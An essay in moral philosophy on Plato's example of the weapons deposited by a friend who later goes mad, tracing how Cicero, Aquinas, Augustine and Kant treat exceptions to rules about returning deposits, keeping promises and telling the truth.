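# Returning a weapon to a madman: Plato's counterexample to justice as rule-following

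## Plato's case and what it refutes

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, written around 380 BCE, Socrates describes a man who is keeping weapons for a friend. The friend was sane when he handed them over, but has since gone mad and demands them back. Socrates and his host agree that the man should not return them, so they give up the idea that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Later writers, including Cicero and Thomas Aquinas, used this example to show that a good general rule can give the wrong answer in an unusual case.

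The *Republic* asks what justice is and whether a just person lives better than an unjust one. The Greek word for justice, *dikaiosunē*, covers more than fair shares or legal rights. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, explains it as morally right conduct in general, so a definition of it would have to be equally broad.

The host is Cephalus, an old and very rich man who lives in the Piraeus, the port of Athens. He was a real person, and Rout (2025), in *The Role of Cephalus in Plato's Republic*, sets out the ancient evidence about him. He was a metic (a resident foreigner) and owned the largest shield factory in Athens. His son Lysias, a famous orator, later claimed in a speech that the family had lived there for thirty years without once appearing in court as prosecutor or defendant. Another son, Polemarchus, takes over the argument when Cephalus leaves. Plato's first readers knew that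 the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens briefly after its defeat by Sparta, had executed Polemarchus without trial and seized the family's property.

### The deposit

The weapons in the story are a deposit, something handed over for safekeeping and returned when the owner asks. Many English translations use "borrowed" instead. Weiss (2022), in *Cephalus, Polemarchus, and Socrates on Justice*, objects to this because Socrates, returning to the case a few lines later, uses a verb that means entrusting a thing to someone. An older translation, reproduced in Lee (2000), *Dilemma from Plato's Republic, Book I*, has the friend depositing his arms. The difference matters somewhat because a keeper, unlike a borrower who gets to use the thing, holds it purely for the owner's sake. The keeper therefore has no excuse for not giving it back, so if any duty to return things looks absolute, this one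 does.

It was also the example that a Greek or Roman reader would expect. In the notes to his 1930 translation of Plato's *Republic*, Paul Shorey explains that because banks were rare, returning a deposit was the typical example of just conduct throughout antiquity, and he cites Herodotus, Democritus, Philo and Juvenal. Plato himself uses the example again in Book IV, where one mark of the just man is that he would not make off with a deposit. Shorey adds that salt was a symbol of justice because it preserves what it receives, and that a Latin poet could call the earth "most just" because it gives back the seed with interest. Socrates picked the act that people used to illustrate honesty and found a case in which an honest man would refuse to do it.

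### The exchange and the argument

After Cephalus talks about old age and money, Socrates asks him what the greatest benefit of his wealth has been. Cephalus answers that it spares a decent man from having to cheat or deceive anyone, and from dying while he still owes a sacrifice to a god or a debt to a man. He says these things weigh on the old because they begin to fear the stories about punishment in Hades that they used to laugh at.

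Socrates admires the sentiment, then asks whether justice is, without qualification, telling the truth and paying back what one has received, or whether these actions are sometimes just and sometimes unjust. He gives the case of the mad friend. He supposes everyone would admit that one ought not to return the weapons, and that a man who did so would not be acting justly. Nor would a man who insisted on telling the friend nothing but the truth. This second half of the example leads to the later quarrels about lying. Cephalus agrees at once, and Socrates concludes, "Then this is not the definition of justice."

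Leaving the truth-telling aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. If justice is giving back what one has received, then every act of giving back is just.
2. Returning the weapons to the mad friend is an act of giving back what one has received.
3. So, if the definition is right, returning the weapons is just.
4. Returning the weapons is not just.
5. So the definition is wrong.

The mad friend is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim to be false. The argument has an ordinary form: if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion.

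Step 1 depends on the unstated assumption that a definition must fit every case, however odd. McAleer points out that Cephalus could have questioned this. Aristotle, Plato's student, thought that moral truths hold only for the most part. Socrates gives no argument for step 4. He appeals to what everyone would say, and he was probably right about that, since Shorey mentions a proverb about giving a knife to a child or a madman. Cephalus could have kept his definition and insisted that the weapons go back, but few people would agree with him, because most of us are surer about a case like this than about any general account of justice.

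The argument shows only that returning what one has received is not always just. It does not show that returning things is often unjust, since one unjust return in ten thousand would be enough to refute the rule. Nor does it show that no rule could work. "Never arm a madman" is also a general rule, and the case is consistent with it. Shorey connects the passage with the much broader Platonic doctrine that no act is good or bad in itself. Plato may well have held this doctrine, but a single example cannot establish it.

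### What Cephalus could have answered

Cephalus concedes at once, but commentators have since defended him. Some object that he never defined justice and was only answering Socrates' question about money. Cashen (2011), in *Cephalus and Euthydemus*, argues that Socrates could accept what Cephalus said about money, and Rout writes that Socrates turns a few remarks into a definition, "projecting his own philosophical agenda" onto them. DiRado (2014), in *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times*, finds Socrates' question about justice less abrupt, because Cephalus has just described an old man reviewing his life like an account book, looking for wrongs to put right. That review requires some standard for what counts as a wrong.

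The complaint may be right that this is unfair to Cephalus, but it doesn't affect the argument, since a false claim is false whoever makes it. In any case, when Socrates says that this is not the definition of justice, Polemarchus interrupts to say that it is, if the poet Simonides is to be believed.

A more promising reply is to add an exception clause to the rule so that it no longer covers the troublesome case. The rule becomes "give back what you have received, unless the owner is mad." People amend rules this way all the time, and often they are right to. In McAleer's example, a friend complains that a good friend would have helped him move house, but you were in hospital donating a kidney. The sensible conclusion is that good friends help when they are able to, which preserves the link between friendship and helping.

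Socrates does not discuss this reply with Cephalus, but his next example counts against it. He asks Polemarchus about a deposit of gold whose return would harm the friend who receives it. He does not mention madness, so the clause "unless the owner is mad" does not help. The wider clause "unless returning it would do harm" would cover this case, but anyone applying it has to know what harms people and how much harm is enough, and the rule about giving things back covers neither point. This gap is a serious weakness in a definition but a smaller one in a working rule. Cicero and Aquinas further explored what happens to working rules as more such clauses are added.

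Another reply starts from Socrates' own remark to Polemarchus that what the man deposited is still "due to him in a sense", which Polemarchus accepts. ("In a sense" is Shorey's translation of the particle *pou*, which can mean as little as "I suppose", so not much should rest on the phrase.) If the weapons are still due, the friend keeps his claim to them despite his madness, but something else outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* treats the case this way, as a conflict between two norms, repaying one's debts and protecting others from harm. Protecting others so clearly takes priority that the entry does not count the case as a genuine dilemma. The keeper can also return the weapons later, when the owner no longer threatens anyone.

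If the friend recovers, what the keeper owes him depends on whether his claim to the weapons was cancelled or only outweighed. If his madness cancelled the claim, the keeper may keep the weapons. But if the need to protect people only outweighed it, the keeper must return them as soon as the danger has passed, and probably owes him an explanation as well. Most people would surely take the second view.

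This preserves part of what Cephalus believed. He could say that a deposit always gives its owner a claim to its return, even if the owner has gone mad, and no case of this kind would refute him. But Socrates asked what justice is, so Cephalus would still have to explain when a just man should refuse to return what he owes.

### Polemarchus's repair

Cephalus hands the argument to his son Polemarchus and leaves to see to a sacrifice. Polemarchus starts from a line he attributes to Simonides, that it is just to give each person what is due to him. When Socrates presses him on the mad friend, he explains that friends owe it to friends to do them good and no harm. Returning the weapons would harm the friend, so the keeper does not owe him their return. This changes the earlier view that the deposit was still due "in a sense", because on Polemarchus's account the keeper who refuses gives his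 friend exactly what is due and leaves no obligation unmet.

The other half of Polemarchus's account is that enemies are due some harm, and the whole account fails under questioning. Socrates treats justice as a craft, like medicine or navigation, and asks what it is useful for in peacetime. Polemarchus's best answer is the safekeeping of money, so justice is useful only for things nobody is using. Socrates adds that whoever is good at guarding a thing is also good at stealing it, which makes the just man a kind of thief. McAleer thinks Polemarchus should have rejected the comparison with crafts, because a craft, unlike a virtue, can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Socrates' next objection, which does not depend on that comparison, is that people misjudge one another, so a man who is wrong about his friends will help the bad and harm the good. Polemarchus then amends his definition so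 that a friend must really be good as well as seem so.

Socrates then argues against the idea that harm can be just. Harming a horse makes it worse as a horse, and harming a man makes him worse in the excellence proper to men, which Polemarchus agrees is justice. But the just cannot use justice to make people unjust, any more than musicians can use music to make people unmusical. Socrates concludes that the just man harms nobody, friend or enemy.

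Weiss (2024), in *Appreciating Republic*, argues that Socrates really believes that "in no case is it just to harm anyone" and isn't just saying it to beat Polemarchus. The principle is as general as the rule that Cephalus gave up, and Socrates asserts it a few pages later without listing any exceptions. If he believes it, he evidently does not object to universal claims as such. The principle also seems to explain why the weapons should not be returned to the mad friend, though the fit is not perfect. Harm in this argument means making someone less just, and a madman who gets his sword back may injure himself without becoming less just.

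### The act, the manner and the person

There is some disagreement about what Socrates was asking. In Shorey's translation, he asks whether the same actions may be "sometimes just and sometimes unjust". The Greek has adverbs, *dikaiōs* and *adikōs*, so a closer translation would be whether one can do these same things sometimes justly and sometimes unjustly. On a reading that emphasizes the adverbs, Socrates is asking whether a man who gives something back does so justly, not whether giving back is a just kind of act. Cephalus's mistake would then be to look for justice in a list of acts, and a longer list with better exceptions would repeat that mistake. Shorey quotes a Stoic version of the distinction from Cicero, for whom returning a deposit is merely an appropriate act, while returning it justly is a fully right one.

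This is attractive, but it works only if "justly" covers the circumstances of the act, above all the state of the person receiving the weapons, as well as the spirit in which a man acts. Socrates goes on to say that one ought not to return the weapons at all, and no frame of mind would make it just to give a sword to a madman.

Weiss's reading centres on that person. On her account, Cephalus follows rules without considering the real person they affect. She notes that he and Socrates have different kinds of rule-breaking in mind. Cephalus imagines a man who gains by not paying his own debt, whereas Socrates imagines a failure to repay that benefits the friend and, she adds, perhaps other people too. A rule against the first kind of breach will also forbid the second if nobody checks whom the breach helps.

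DiRado is kinder to Cephalus, in whose reading his rules come from business, where honesty mostly requires prompt payment, and mislead him only when he applies them to friendship. Even then, Cephalus gives the right answer as soon as Socrates describes the friend. This reading seems fair, since a man who saw only the rule would have hesitated or returned the weapons. The case refutes the formula that Socrates drew from Cephalus's remarks, but it leaves open whether Cephalus had ever lived by it.

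### Xenophon's version

Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, tells a similar story in his recollections, the *Memorabilia*. Socrates talks to Euthydemus, a young man who collects books and thinks he is as just as anyone. Socrates suggests making two columns, J for the works of justice and I for the works of injustice. Euthydemus puts lying, deceit, doing mischief and selling people into slavery under I, and says it would be monstrous to put any of them under J.

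Socrates then asks about a general who enslaves an unjust and hostile city, deceives the enemy and plunders their goods. Euthydemus concedes that all of this is just and says he had been thinking only of friends. So they revise the lists to say that such acts are just towards enemies and unjust towards friends. Socrates responds with three counterexamples. A general tells his disheartened troops that reinforcements are coming when none are. A father gets his sick son to take medicine by passing it off as food. A man takes away the sword of a friend who is suffering from depression because he fears the friend will kill himself. Euthydemus puts all three under J and takes back what he said.

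The sword is the obvious parallel, but it involves a bolder interference. Plato's keeper already has the weapons and declines to return them, whereas Xenophon's man takes something that was never in his care from a friend who has not asked him for anything, and only the owner is in danger. Euthydemus accepts this without objecting. Plato's case shows that an act people regard as just can be unjust, and Xenophon's shows the reverse, that acts from the unjust column can be just.

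Xenophon also shows an exception clause failing. "Unless they are enemies" is a reasonable repair and handles every example that prompted it, but Socrates then gives new examples that it does not handle. Euthydemus loses all confidence in his answers before the conversation ends, though this does not prove that every such repair will fail.

### Who decides that the owner is mad?

In Plato's story, Socrates stipulates that the friend has gone mad, and nobody asks how the keeper knows. In a real case somebody has to judge whether the owner is sane, and the person best placed to do so is the keeper. A dishonest keeper could therefore claim that the owner was mad as an excuse for not returning the goods. This danger is greatest with deposits, because the duty to return them exists so that the owner can get his property back without first convincing the keeper that he deserves it.

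The political theorist C. Douglas Lummis applied the case to a dispute of this kind. In *The Madman and the Sword*, an essay based on talks to anti-war groups in Japan, Lummis (2004) takes the sword to stand for the violent power of the state and the madness for that of rulers who recognise no limits. This reading goes well beyond the few lines in Book I, and he reaches it through the portrait of the tyrant later in the dialogue. He asks whether a defence pact your country had signed with the Weimar Republic would still mean the same thing once Weimar had turned into the Nazi regime, even though international law would still bind you to it.

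His real subject is the security treaty between Japan and the United States, made in 1952 and revised in 1960. He argues that its Japanese supporters accepted it on the assumption that American policy rested on containment and deterrence. Since the start of the "war on terrorism", the American government had claimed the right to attack pre-emptively, to change foreign governments by force, and to seize foreigners abroad and hold them without trial. He doubts that an obligation taken on under the old policy extends to the new one.

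Here the party bound by the promise, or someone speaking for it, declares the other party mad. The American government of 2004 would have rejected the diagnosis, and plenty of people who disliked its policies would have called them wrong or reckless rather than insane. Lummis does not say who is entitled to decide whether a party is mad. He offers evidence that anyone could check, mostly public announcements and two wars, which is better than a keeper's private impression of his friend's state of mind. But a signatory could still call its ally mad whenever a treaty becomes burdensome.

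Two points in the ancient discussions make the keeper's judgement less dangerous. First, if the owner's claim is outweighed but not cancelled, the keeper may delay returning the weapon but may not keep it for good. A mistaken delay loses the owner some time, whereas a mistaken return may get someone killed. Second, outsiders can use Weiss's question about who gains from breaking the rule to assess the keeper's motives, since a keeper who locks the weapons away is easier to believe than one who sells them. Neither point helps an owner who is sane but furious and needs his weapons immediately.

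## Keeping back the sword: Cicero and Aquinas

More than three centuries after Socrates used the mad friend to refute a definition, the Roman statesman Cicero used a similar madman to give advice. Cicero's *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), which Walter Miller translated in 1913, is a long letter to his son Marcus, a twenty-one-year-old student in Athens. Cicero wrote it in 44 BCE, the year of Caesar's murder, after he had left Rome in fear of Mark Antony. In the first two books he mostly follows the Stoic philosopher Panaetius, but the third, where the sword appears, is more his own. Practical advice like Cicero's can include rules with exceptions, as long as it explains how to recognise them.

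### Cicero's two tests

Cicero writes in Book I that returning a deposit and keeping a promise are among the acts that seem most worthy of a just man, yet on some occasions they become the opposite. To tell when this has happened, he goes back to what he calls the foundations of justice: harm no one, and serve the common good. He then adds, in Miller's English, "When these are modified under changed circumstances, moral duty also undergoes a change". His examples make it clear enough that the principles stay the same and that what a person must do to satisfy them varies. Miller's "these" seems to refer to the principles, but the Latin has only the neuter plural *ea*, which could equally refer to acts such as returning a deposit.

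In Book III a man leaves his sword with you while he is in his right mind and asks for it back when he is insane. Returning it would be a *peccatum*, a wrong (Miller's "criminal" is a bit strong). Refusing would be your *officium*, your duty, so you would break no duty and need no forgiveness. Plato's keeper and owner are friends, and Polemarchus thought the refusal depended on what friends owe each other. In Cicero's version it cannot, because he calls the owner only "someone". If the owner recovers, the circumstances change again and the duty to return the sword presumably comes back, though Cicero doesn't discuss this.

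Cicero's next case is a man who leaves money with you and then makes war on your common country. Cicero thinks you should not return it, because that would harm the state, which should matter to you more than anything else. This owner is sane and would welcome the money, so only the harm to other people counts against giving it back. But in a civil war, each side thinks the other is attacking the country. Earlier in the same book, Cicero accuses Caesar of murdering the fatherland. By his test, a Roman who was holding Caesar's money when Caesar marched on Italy in 49 BCE should have kept it, but a supporter of Caesar could have used the same test to keep Pompey's.

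### Promises better broken

Cicero treats deposits and promises together, and most of his stories concern promises. The sun god promised his son Phaethon anything he wanted, and Phaethon asked to ride in his father's chariot and was killed by lightning. Neptune granted Theseus three wishes, and Theseus, who suspected his son Hippolytus of an affair with Hippolytus's stepmother, wished him dead and then grieved for him. Agamemnon vowed to give the goddess Diana the most beautiful creature born that year in his kingdom, who turned out to be his daughter Iphigenia. These promises were open-ended, and nobody making them had the terrible case in mind, so it is easy to supply a tacit condition, a limit that was left unstated.

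In his more everyday examples, Cicero relies on a further principle, that you may break a promise if keeping it would harm you more than it would benefit the other person. A man who has agreed to appear in court as an advocate may stay home if his son falls dangerously ill, and Cicero thinks a client who complained of desertion would misunderstand what duty is. Another man receives a remedy for dropsy, a swelling caused by retained fluid, on condition that if it cures him he will never use it again. Years later the disease returns, and the giver refuses him permission. Cicero says he may take the remedy anyway, because the refusal is inhuman and using the remedy does the giver no harm.

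No tacit condition explains the dropsy case. The man would have almost no reason to want the remedy unless the disease returned, so his promise was about exactly that situation. Cicero releases him because keeping the promise would now harm him too much, a reason that many people who break their word could also give.

Cicero saw the danger when he came to Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians had captured. They sent him to Rome under oath to come back unless the Romans released certain prisoners. Regulus advised the senate against releasing them, then went back to die under torture. By the principle that excused the advocate, he should have stayed at home, since he lost everything by returning and Carthage gained very little. Cicero even has his critics argue, as he had about the sword, that keeping the oath seemed right but turned out not to be, because the enemy had extorted it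 by force.

Cicero rejects the argument. An oath calls on a god as witness, so breaking it violates good faith, and disgrace is a worse evil than pain. He warns that people who say they owe no faith to the faithless may be looking for an excuse for perjury. He makes an exception for pirates: you need not pay them a ransom even if you swore to, because a pirate is not a lawful enemy. This explains why Regulus had to keep his oath, but someone who has only made a promise may still weigh his own losses against another person's gain, and nobody else checks his judgment.

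Another of Cicero's cases suggests a better check, that a man who breaks his promise should gain nothing by it. A rich man will leave a wise man a hundred million sesterces if he promises to dance in the Forum in broad daylight before he receives the inheritance. The wise man promises. Cicero wishes he hadn't, but thinks that if the wise man believes the dancing is shameful, he should break his word and take none of the money. He may still dance if he means to give the money to the state in a grave crisis.

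### Laws and equity

A lawmaker, like a man making a promise, has to speak before he knows every case. In Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), a visitor argues that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ and nothing in human life stays the same. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders. A doctor who left written instructions before a journey would change them if he came home early and found that the weather had changed, and the visitor would allow a ruler with real knowledge to change the laws in the same way. For everyone else, he says, the next best course is to forbid any breach of the law, because laws come from long experience, and an official who breaks them without knowledge, for gain or as a favour, does more damage than rigid rules do.

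Aristotle allows more room for correction. In *Of equity*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes equity (*epieikeia*) as correcting a law where its generality makes it fail. The lawmaker writes for most cases, knowing that he will miss some, and the fault lies in the variety of human action rather than in him or his law. Whoever corrects the law should decide as the lawmaker would if he were present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bends to fit the stone. He adds that the equitable man takes less than his due even when the law is on his side.

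### Aquinas on most cases and a few

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, took the concept of equity from Aristotle and used examples very like Cicero's madman and enemy of the state. Augustine, writing between the two, had used the sword in discussing lies. Aquinas discusses the deposit at least four times in his *Summa Theologiae*, and he explains the exception differently depending on the question he is answering.

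In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas asks whether the moral law that human reason can discover is the same for everyone. In geometry, he says, the conclusions hold as strictly as the principles, so the angles of every triangle equal two right angles. Practical reasoning is different because it deals with human actions, which vary. It is always right to act in accordance with reason, and it follows, "as a sort of particular conclusion", that one should return a deposit. But this conclusion is true only *ut in pluribus*, in most cases. It fails, for instance, when the owner is trying to harm your country.

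A second explanation, in New Advent's *Question 57. Right*, is that human nature is changeable. If people's wills were always upright, we would always have to return deposits. We sometimes withhold them because the owner may misuse them, as when a madman or an enemy of the state demands his weapons. This explanation fits the enemy better than the madman, who is ill and may intend nothing wicked. The explanation in *Epieikeia*, the question on equity, does not depend on the owner's character. It is that no lawmaker can write a rule that never fails, and in these two cases following the letter of the law would defeat the justice and common good it is meant to serve.

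### Adding exceptions to the rule

In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas briefly objects to an obvious response, which is to write the exceptions into the rule. He says that the more conditions we add, the more ways the rule can fail, whether by requiring us to return the thing or by requiring us not to. He gives no example, but one is easy to construct.

1. *Return a deposit when the owner asks for it.* The madman asks for his sword, and he gets it.
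2. *Return it unless the owner is mad.* A sane man who has taken up arms against your city asks for his money to pay his troops, and he gets it.
3. *Return it unless the owner is mad or at war with your country.* A sane and loyal neighbour has just learned that his brother cheated him. He asks for his axe, tells you what he is going to do with it, and gets it.
4. *Return it unless the owner is mad, or at war with your country, or means to hurt somebody with it.* Raiders are climbing the wall and a watchman asks for his sword. He certainly means to hurt somebody, so you keep it.

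Each clause prevents some wrongful returns but also forbids some rightful ones. The last clause prevents the murder but leaves the watchman unarmed. The clause about madness would keep a cold madman from getting back his own cloak, which he should have.

If the last clause were changed to "means to hurt somebody unjustly", it would be hard to find a counterexample to the rule. But the keeper would then have to work out what is unjust before applying the rule, and a rule about deposits is useful mainly because it spares him that work.

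Aquinas's own examples of added conditions are returning a thing with certain precautions or in a certain manner, which sounds more like "return it in front of two witnesses" than "unless he is mad". The witness rule also fails if the owner urgently needs his property one night and nobody else is around. In the English translation, Aquinas also says that the rule fails more often as we descend to particulars, which is more doubtful. A rule with more ways to fail may still fail less often, and someone who applied the fourth version carefully would probably do less harm than someone who applied the first. But that person would need to know whether the owner is sane, which side he is on and what he intends, and could be wrong about any of these. The bare rule requires knowing only who owns the thing and whether the owner has asked for it.

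Aquinas also says in *The Force of Human Law* that even a lawmaker who could foresee every case should not list them all, because the result would confuse readers. The lawmaker should write for what happens most of the time and leave the rest to equity.

### What the keeper may do with the sword

Even when equity excuses the keeper from the rule, he still has duties. Without them, equity would be a dangerous virtue. Aquinas sets them out in *Restitution*, where an objector argues that we need not always return things to the person we got them from, since returning a sword to a *furiosus* might hurt him or others. Alfred Freddoso translates the word as "furious with anger", although it is the usual Latin term for a madman. Aquinas's reply applies to either kind of owner. When the thing would clearly do serious harm, the keeper should not return it "at that time". He may not take it for himself,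 but must either hold it until he can suitably return it or pass it to someone who will keep it more safely.

Ordinarily, a person holding someone else's property may not delay returning it. Catholic Treasury Network's modern summary of the same question gives Aquinas's rule that keeping another person's property is sinful, just as taking it is, and that only impossibility or the owner's permission excuses a delay. Danger, the reason for keeping back the sword, must therefore be a further exception.

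So the madman still owns his sword. Cicero's language suggests that the duty to return it has become a duty not to return it, whereas for Aquinas the duty remains but is postponed. By the same reasoning, the keeper should return the money of the man at war with his country once the danger is over, a question Cicero leaves open. If the owner dies first, a general rule in *Restitution* gives whatever was due to him to his heir.

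The reason Aquinas gives does not fully support his ruling. He says that restitution is for the benefit of the person who receives it, so one should not make it when it would hurt him. That justifies withholding the sword from the madman, but not withholding money from the enemy, who would benefit from having it. The keeper must justify withholding the money by the harm it would do to others, and Aquinas's appeal to the common good in the question on equity supports that argument.

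### Who may set the letter aside

The objections in *Epieikeia* include the claims that equity makes every subject a judge of the law and that only the ruler may interpret the lawmaker's intention. Aquinas replies that a man who sets aside the letter of the law in one case is judging that case, not the law. He adds that when the lawmaker's intention is obvious, people need only carry it out, not interpret it.

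Aquinas is stricter in *The Force of Human Law*. In his example, a besieged city has a law that its gates must stay shut, but citizens on whom the defence depends reach the gates with the enemy chasing them. The guards should let them in, because the purpose of the law is to save the city. But a subject may decide this for himself only when the danger is sudden and leaves no time to ask. Otherwise the decision belongs to the ruler, and in case of doubt the subject should follow the letter of the law or consult those in charge.

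A keeper whose friend is raving at the door can therefore refuse him at once. If a rebel sends for his money, the keeper probably has time to ask a magistrate. The case is harder when the owner has merely been behaving oddly. If the keeper has nobody to consult, following Aquinas's advice means returning the sword. Just before his remarks on deposits, Cicero praises the rule that we should not do a thing when we doubt whether it is right, which would lead the keeper to hold on to the sword. Cicero's rule seems the better policy for a sword, though Aquinas's advice seems better for a bag of gold.

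Some prohibitions allow no exceptions of this kind. Aquinas says in *Question 57. Right* that no human decree could make theft or adultery just. Part of the reason is that "theft" already means a wrongful taking. In *The Natural Law*, he says it was not theft for the Israelites to carry off the Egyptians' vessels at God's command, because everything belongs to God. He also allows a man in extreme necessity to take other people's goods to help his father, so he must think this is not theft either. "Never steal" has no exceptions for much the same reason as the clause about hurting people "unjustly". The rule is still of some use to the keeper, who becomes a thief if he sells the sword and spends the money, even if its owner is mad.

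These limits guard fairly well against greed. A keeper who must eventually return the gold to the owner or his heir has little reason to claim falsely that the owner is mad, although he might enjoy the use of the gold in the meantime. The limits guard less well against honest mistakes, because a frightened man will think the danger both sudden and obvious, and Aquinas offers no test of obviousness apart from how the case looks to the person in it. They also don't help when the authority whom the keeper consults is an interested party. A ruler short of money can declare the owner an enemy of the country and offer to hold the deposit on the pretext of keeping it safe, and in a civil war two rival rulers may do so.

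## Lying to a dangerous person: Augustine and Kant

A keeper who holds on to the sword still has to say something to the man asking for it. Socrates says that one should also not speak freely to a friend who has gone mad. How much deception this permits depends on how one reads a few words of the Greek.

### "Nothing but the truth"

In Shorey's translation of Plato, the man who "chose to speak nothing but the truth" to his mad friend acts wrongly. The older version in Lee has "always to speak the truth". Zygmuntowicz (2019), in *Lies and Fabrications*, a study of falsehood in the *Republic*, has "the whole truth". The Greek is *panta ... talēthē legein*, literally "to say all the true things". "All" most naturally describes how much the man says, so his fault is telling the friend everything.

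Suppose the keeper says "I won't give you your sword today" and refuses to say where he has put it. He has told part of the truth and nothing false, which is what Socrates recommends on the literal reading. On Shorey's wording, taken strictly, he has spoken nothing but the truth and so acts unjustly unless he also tells a lie, which Socrates can hardly have meant. Socrates' sentence supports concealing, which is leaving the truth unsaid, but gives no clear support to lying, which is saying what one believes false in order to deceive.

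Plato does allow lying elsewhere. In Book II, also in Shorey's *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, Socrates argues that the gods never deceive anyone. He says that everybody hates being deceived in his own soul about the things that matter most, but that falsehood in words is sometimes useful. People can use it against enemies, in stories about a past that nobody remembers, or like a medicine to stop friends who attempt some wrong "owing to madness or folly." The gods need none of this, partly because no madman is a friend of a god. Socrates doesn't mention the weapons here, but a mad friend about to do harm closely resembles the earlier example.

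In Book III, Plato compares lies to medicines, which only doctors should handle, and concludes that only the rulers may lie, for the good of the city. The keeper of the weapon is a private person, so on a strict reading he may not lie to the madman, though Book II seemed to allow it. Even so, Plato never treats lying as wrong in every case. Zygmuntowicz quotes the classicist Malcolm Schofield, who thinks this absolute view hardly occurred to Greek and Roman writers as a serious option before Augustine.

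### Augustine's keeper

Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa, discusses the sword in his *Expositions on the Book of Psalms*, in his comments on a verse of Psalm 5 about the destruction of all who speak a lie. He first considers the midwives in Exodus who lied to Pharaoh to save the newborn sons of Israel. He thinks they deserve praise for their disposition but not for what they did. He expects people who lie only in this way to stop lying altogether in time. Perfect people do not tell even these lies, he says, because a lie kills the liar's soul, while a murderer kills only the body. Someone who lies to save a life therefore slays "his own soul for another's body".

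Augustine thinks that anyone who wants to protect a man from death should be ready to conceal the truth but not to say anything false. People who aren't yet strong enough for this should at least lie only when it is really necessary. He considers lies told in jest or to do good small faults.

Augustine uses the sword to show what does not count as a lie. A man who has promised to return a sword whenever its owner asks refuses when the owner asks in a fit of madness. He doesn't do what he said he would, but he did not lie, because he spoke without duplicity. When he made the promise, he did not imagine that the owner could ask for the sword while mad. The promise therefore had a tacit condition, which Augustine bases on what the man had in mind when he spoke.

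The defence would therefore fail for a keeper who expected the madness. Suppose the owner has had fits before. The keeper expects another and promises to return the sword "whenever you ask", while privately resolving to refuse during a fit. He will do what Augustine's keeper does, for the same good reason, but he has made the promise with a double mind. To avoid this, he would have to state the condition aloud and risk offending his friend.

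The defence also doesn't cover what the keeper says when the owner turns up. If he says he has lost the sword, he is lying, though his kind intention makes the fault small. Augustine's perfect man would refuse openly or keep quiet. Augustine finds good precedents for keeping quiet. Christ told the disciples that he had many things to say which they could not yet bear, and Paul held back from the Corinthians what they weren't ready for. In both cases the listener's condition limits what the speaker should tell him, and Socrates recommends much the same on the literal reading.

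### The bishop who would not lie

In *On Lying*, Augustine tells the story of Firmus, a former bishop of Augustine's home town of Thagaste, who was hiding a fugitive the emperor wanted. When the emperor's officers came, Firmus told them that he could neither lie nor betray a man. They tortured him, but he held out. When the emperor finally met Firmus, he admired him so much that he pardoned the fugitive.

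Augustine imagines a more timid person objecting that a lie is no sin if it hurts nobody and helps somebody, and that it would therefore be foolish to throw away one's health and life "for nothing to people in a rage". Augustine answers with the same verse of the Psalm, which condemns liars without listing any exceptions. The objector replies that the verse means only false witness, and anyone who reads it that way has little reason to copy Firmus. The happy ending also makes Firmus's policy look safer than it is, because the emperor could recognise courage and a man in a fit of madness may not.

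Firmus could refuse to answer because the officers asked only where the fugitive was. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Kant and lying, describes Augustine's harder case, in which the pursuers name a particular place and ask whether the man is there. Refusing to answer would effectively give him away, so Augustine recommends saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." The keeper could say the same about the sword under his bed, and it would work as long as the questioner didn't go and look.

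Augustine also had an argument that doesn't depend on scripture. In *To Consentius, Against Lying*, he opposes Catholics who wanted to expose the Priscillianists, a sect that approved of lying to hide its beliefs, by posing as members. A convert won over this way would ask how he could know that the Catholics weren't still lying to him, and eventually nobody could trust anybody. The madman might ask a similar question after he recovers and discovers that his friend had the sword all along. But he has learned that his friend lies to him when he is out of his mind, and he may well be able to accept that.

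### Kant's answer to Constant

In 1797 Immanuel Kant rested his own case against lying on the loss of trust. His essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (also translated as *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*) opens by quoting an objection from the French writer Benjamin Constant, which Kant then answers. Constant thought that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. As proof he cited a German philosopher who held that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who was chasing our friend and asked whether the friend had taken refuge in our house. Constant held that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

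Kant accepted that he was the philosopher in question, although, as Timmermann points out, he had never defended such a view in print. English-speaking philosophers call the case "the murderer at the door", but neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door.

Kant confines the question to a person who "cannot avoid answering Yes or No". This rules out silence as well as Augustine's clever answer. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, attributes the restriction to the traditional story, in which the pursuer arrives openly, weapon in hand, and threatens to kill the householder too. Kant rejects a right to the truth because he thinks truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another. He holds that a person who must answer owes truthfulness to everyone, however much harm may follow.

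Kant's first argument concerns contracts. He thinks the lie wrongs mankind, though not the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. The liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and then all rights founded on contract lose their force. As a prediction this is weak. Merchants would still sign contracts if everyone lied to murderers, since they could easily tell the two situations apart. Kant says the wrong is formal, meaning that it lies in the principle the liar acts on, even if no one is worse off. But he would still have to show that a principle with so narrow an exception undermines contracts, and he doesn't. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis, who had published it in 1750.

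Kant's second argument is about liability. Suppose your friend has slipped out of the house without your noticing. If you answer honestly that he is inside, the murderer may lose time searching, and the neighbours may catch him. If you lie and say he has gone out, the murderer may leave, meet your friend in the street and kill him. Kant thinks a court could then hold you responsible for the death, however unforeseen it was. He thinks you would not be responsible for harm that followed from telling the truth, because that harm would be accidental and you were not free to say anything else.

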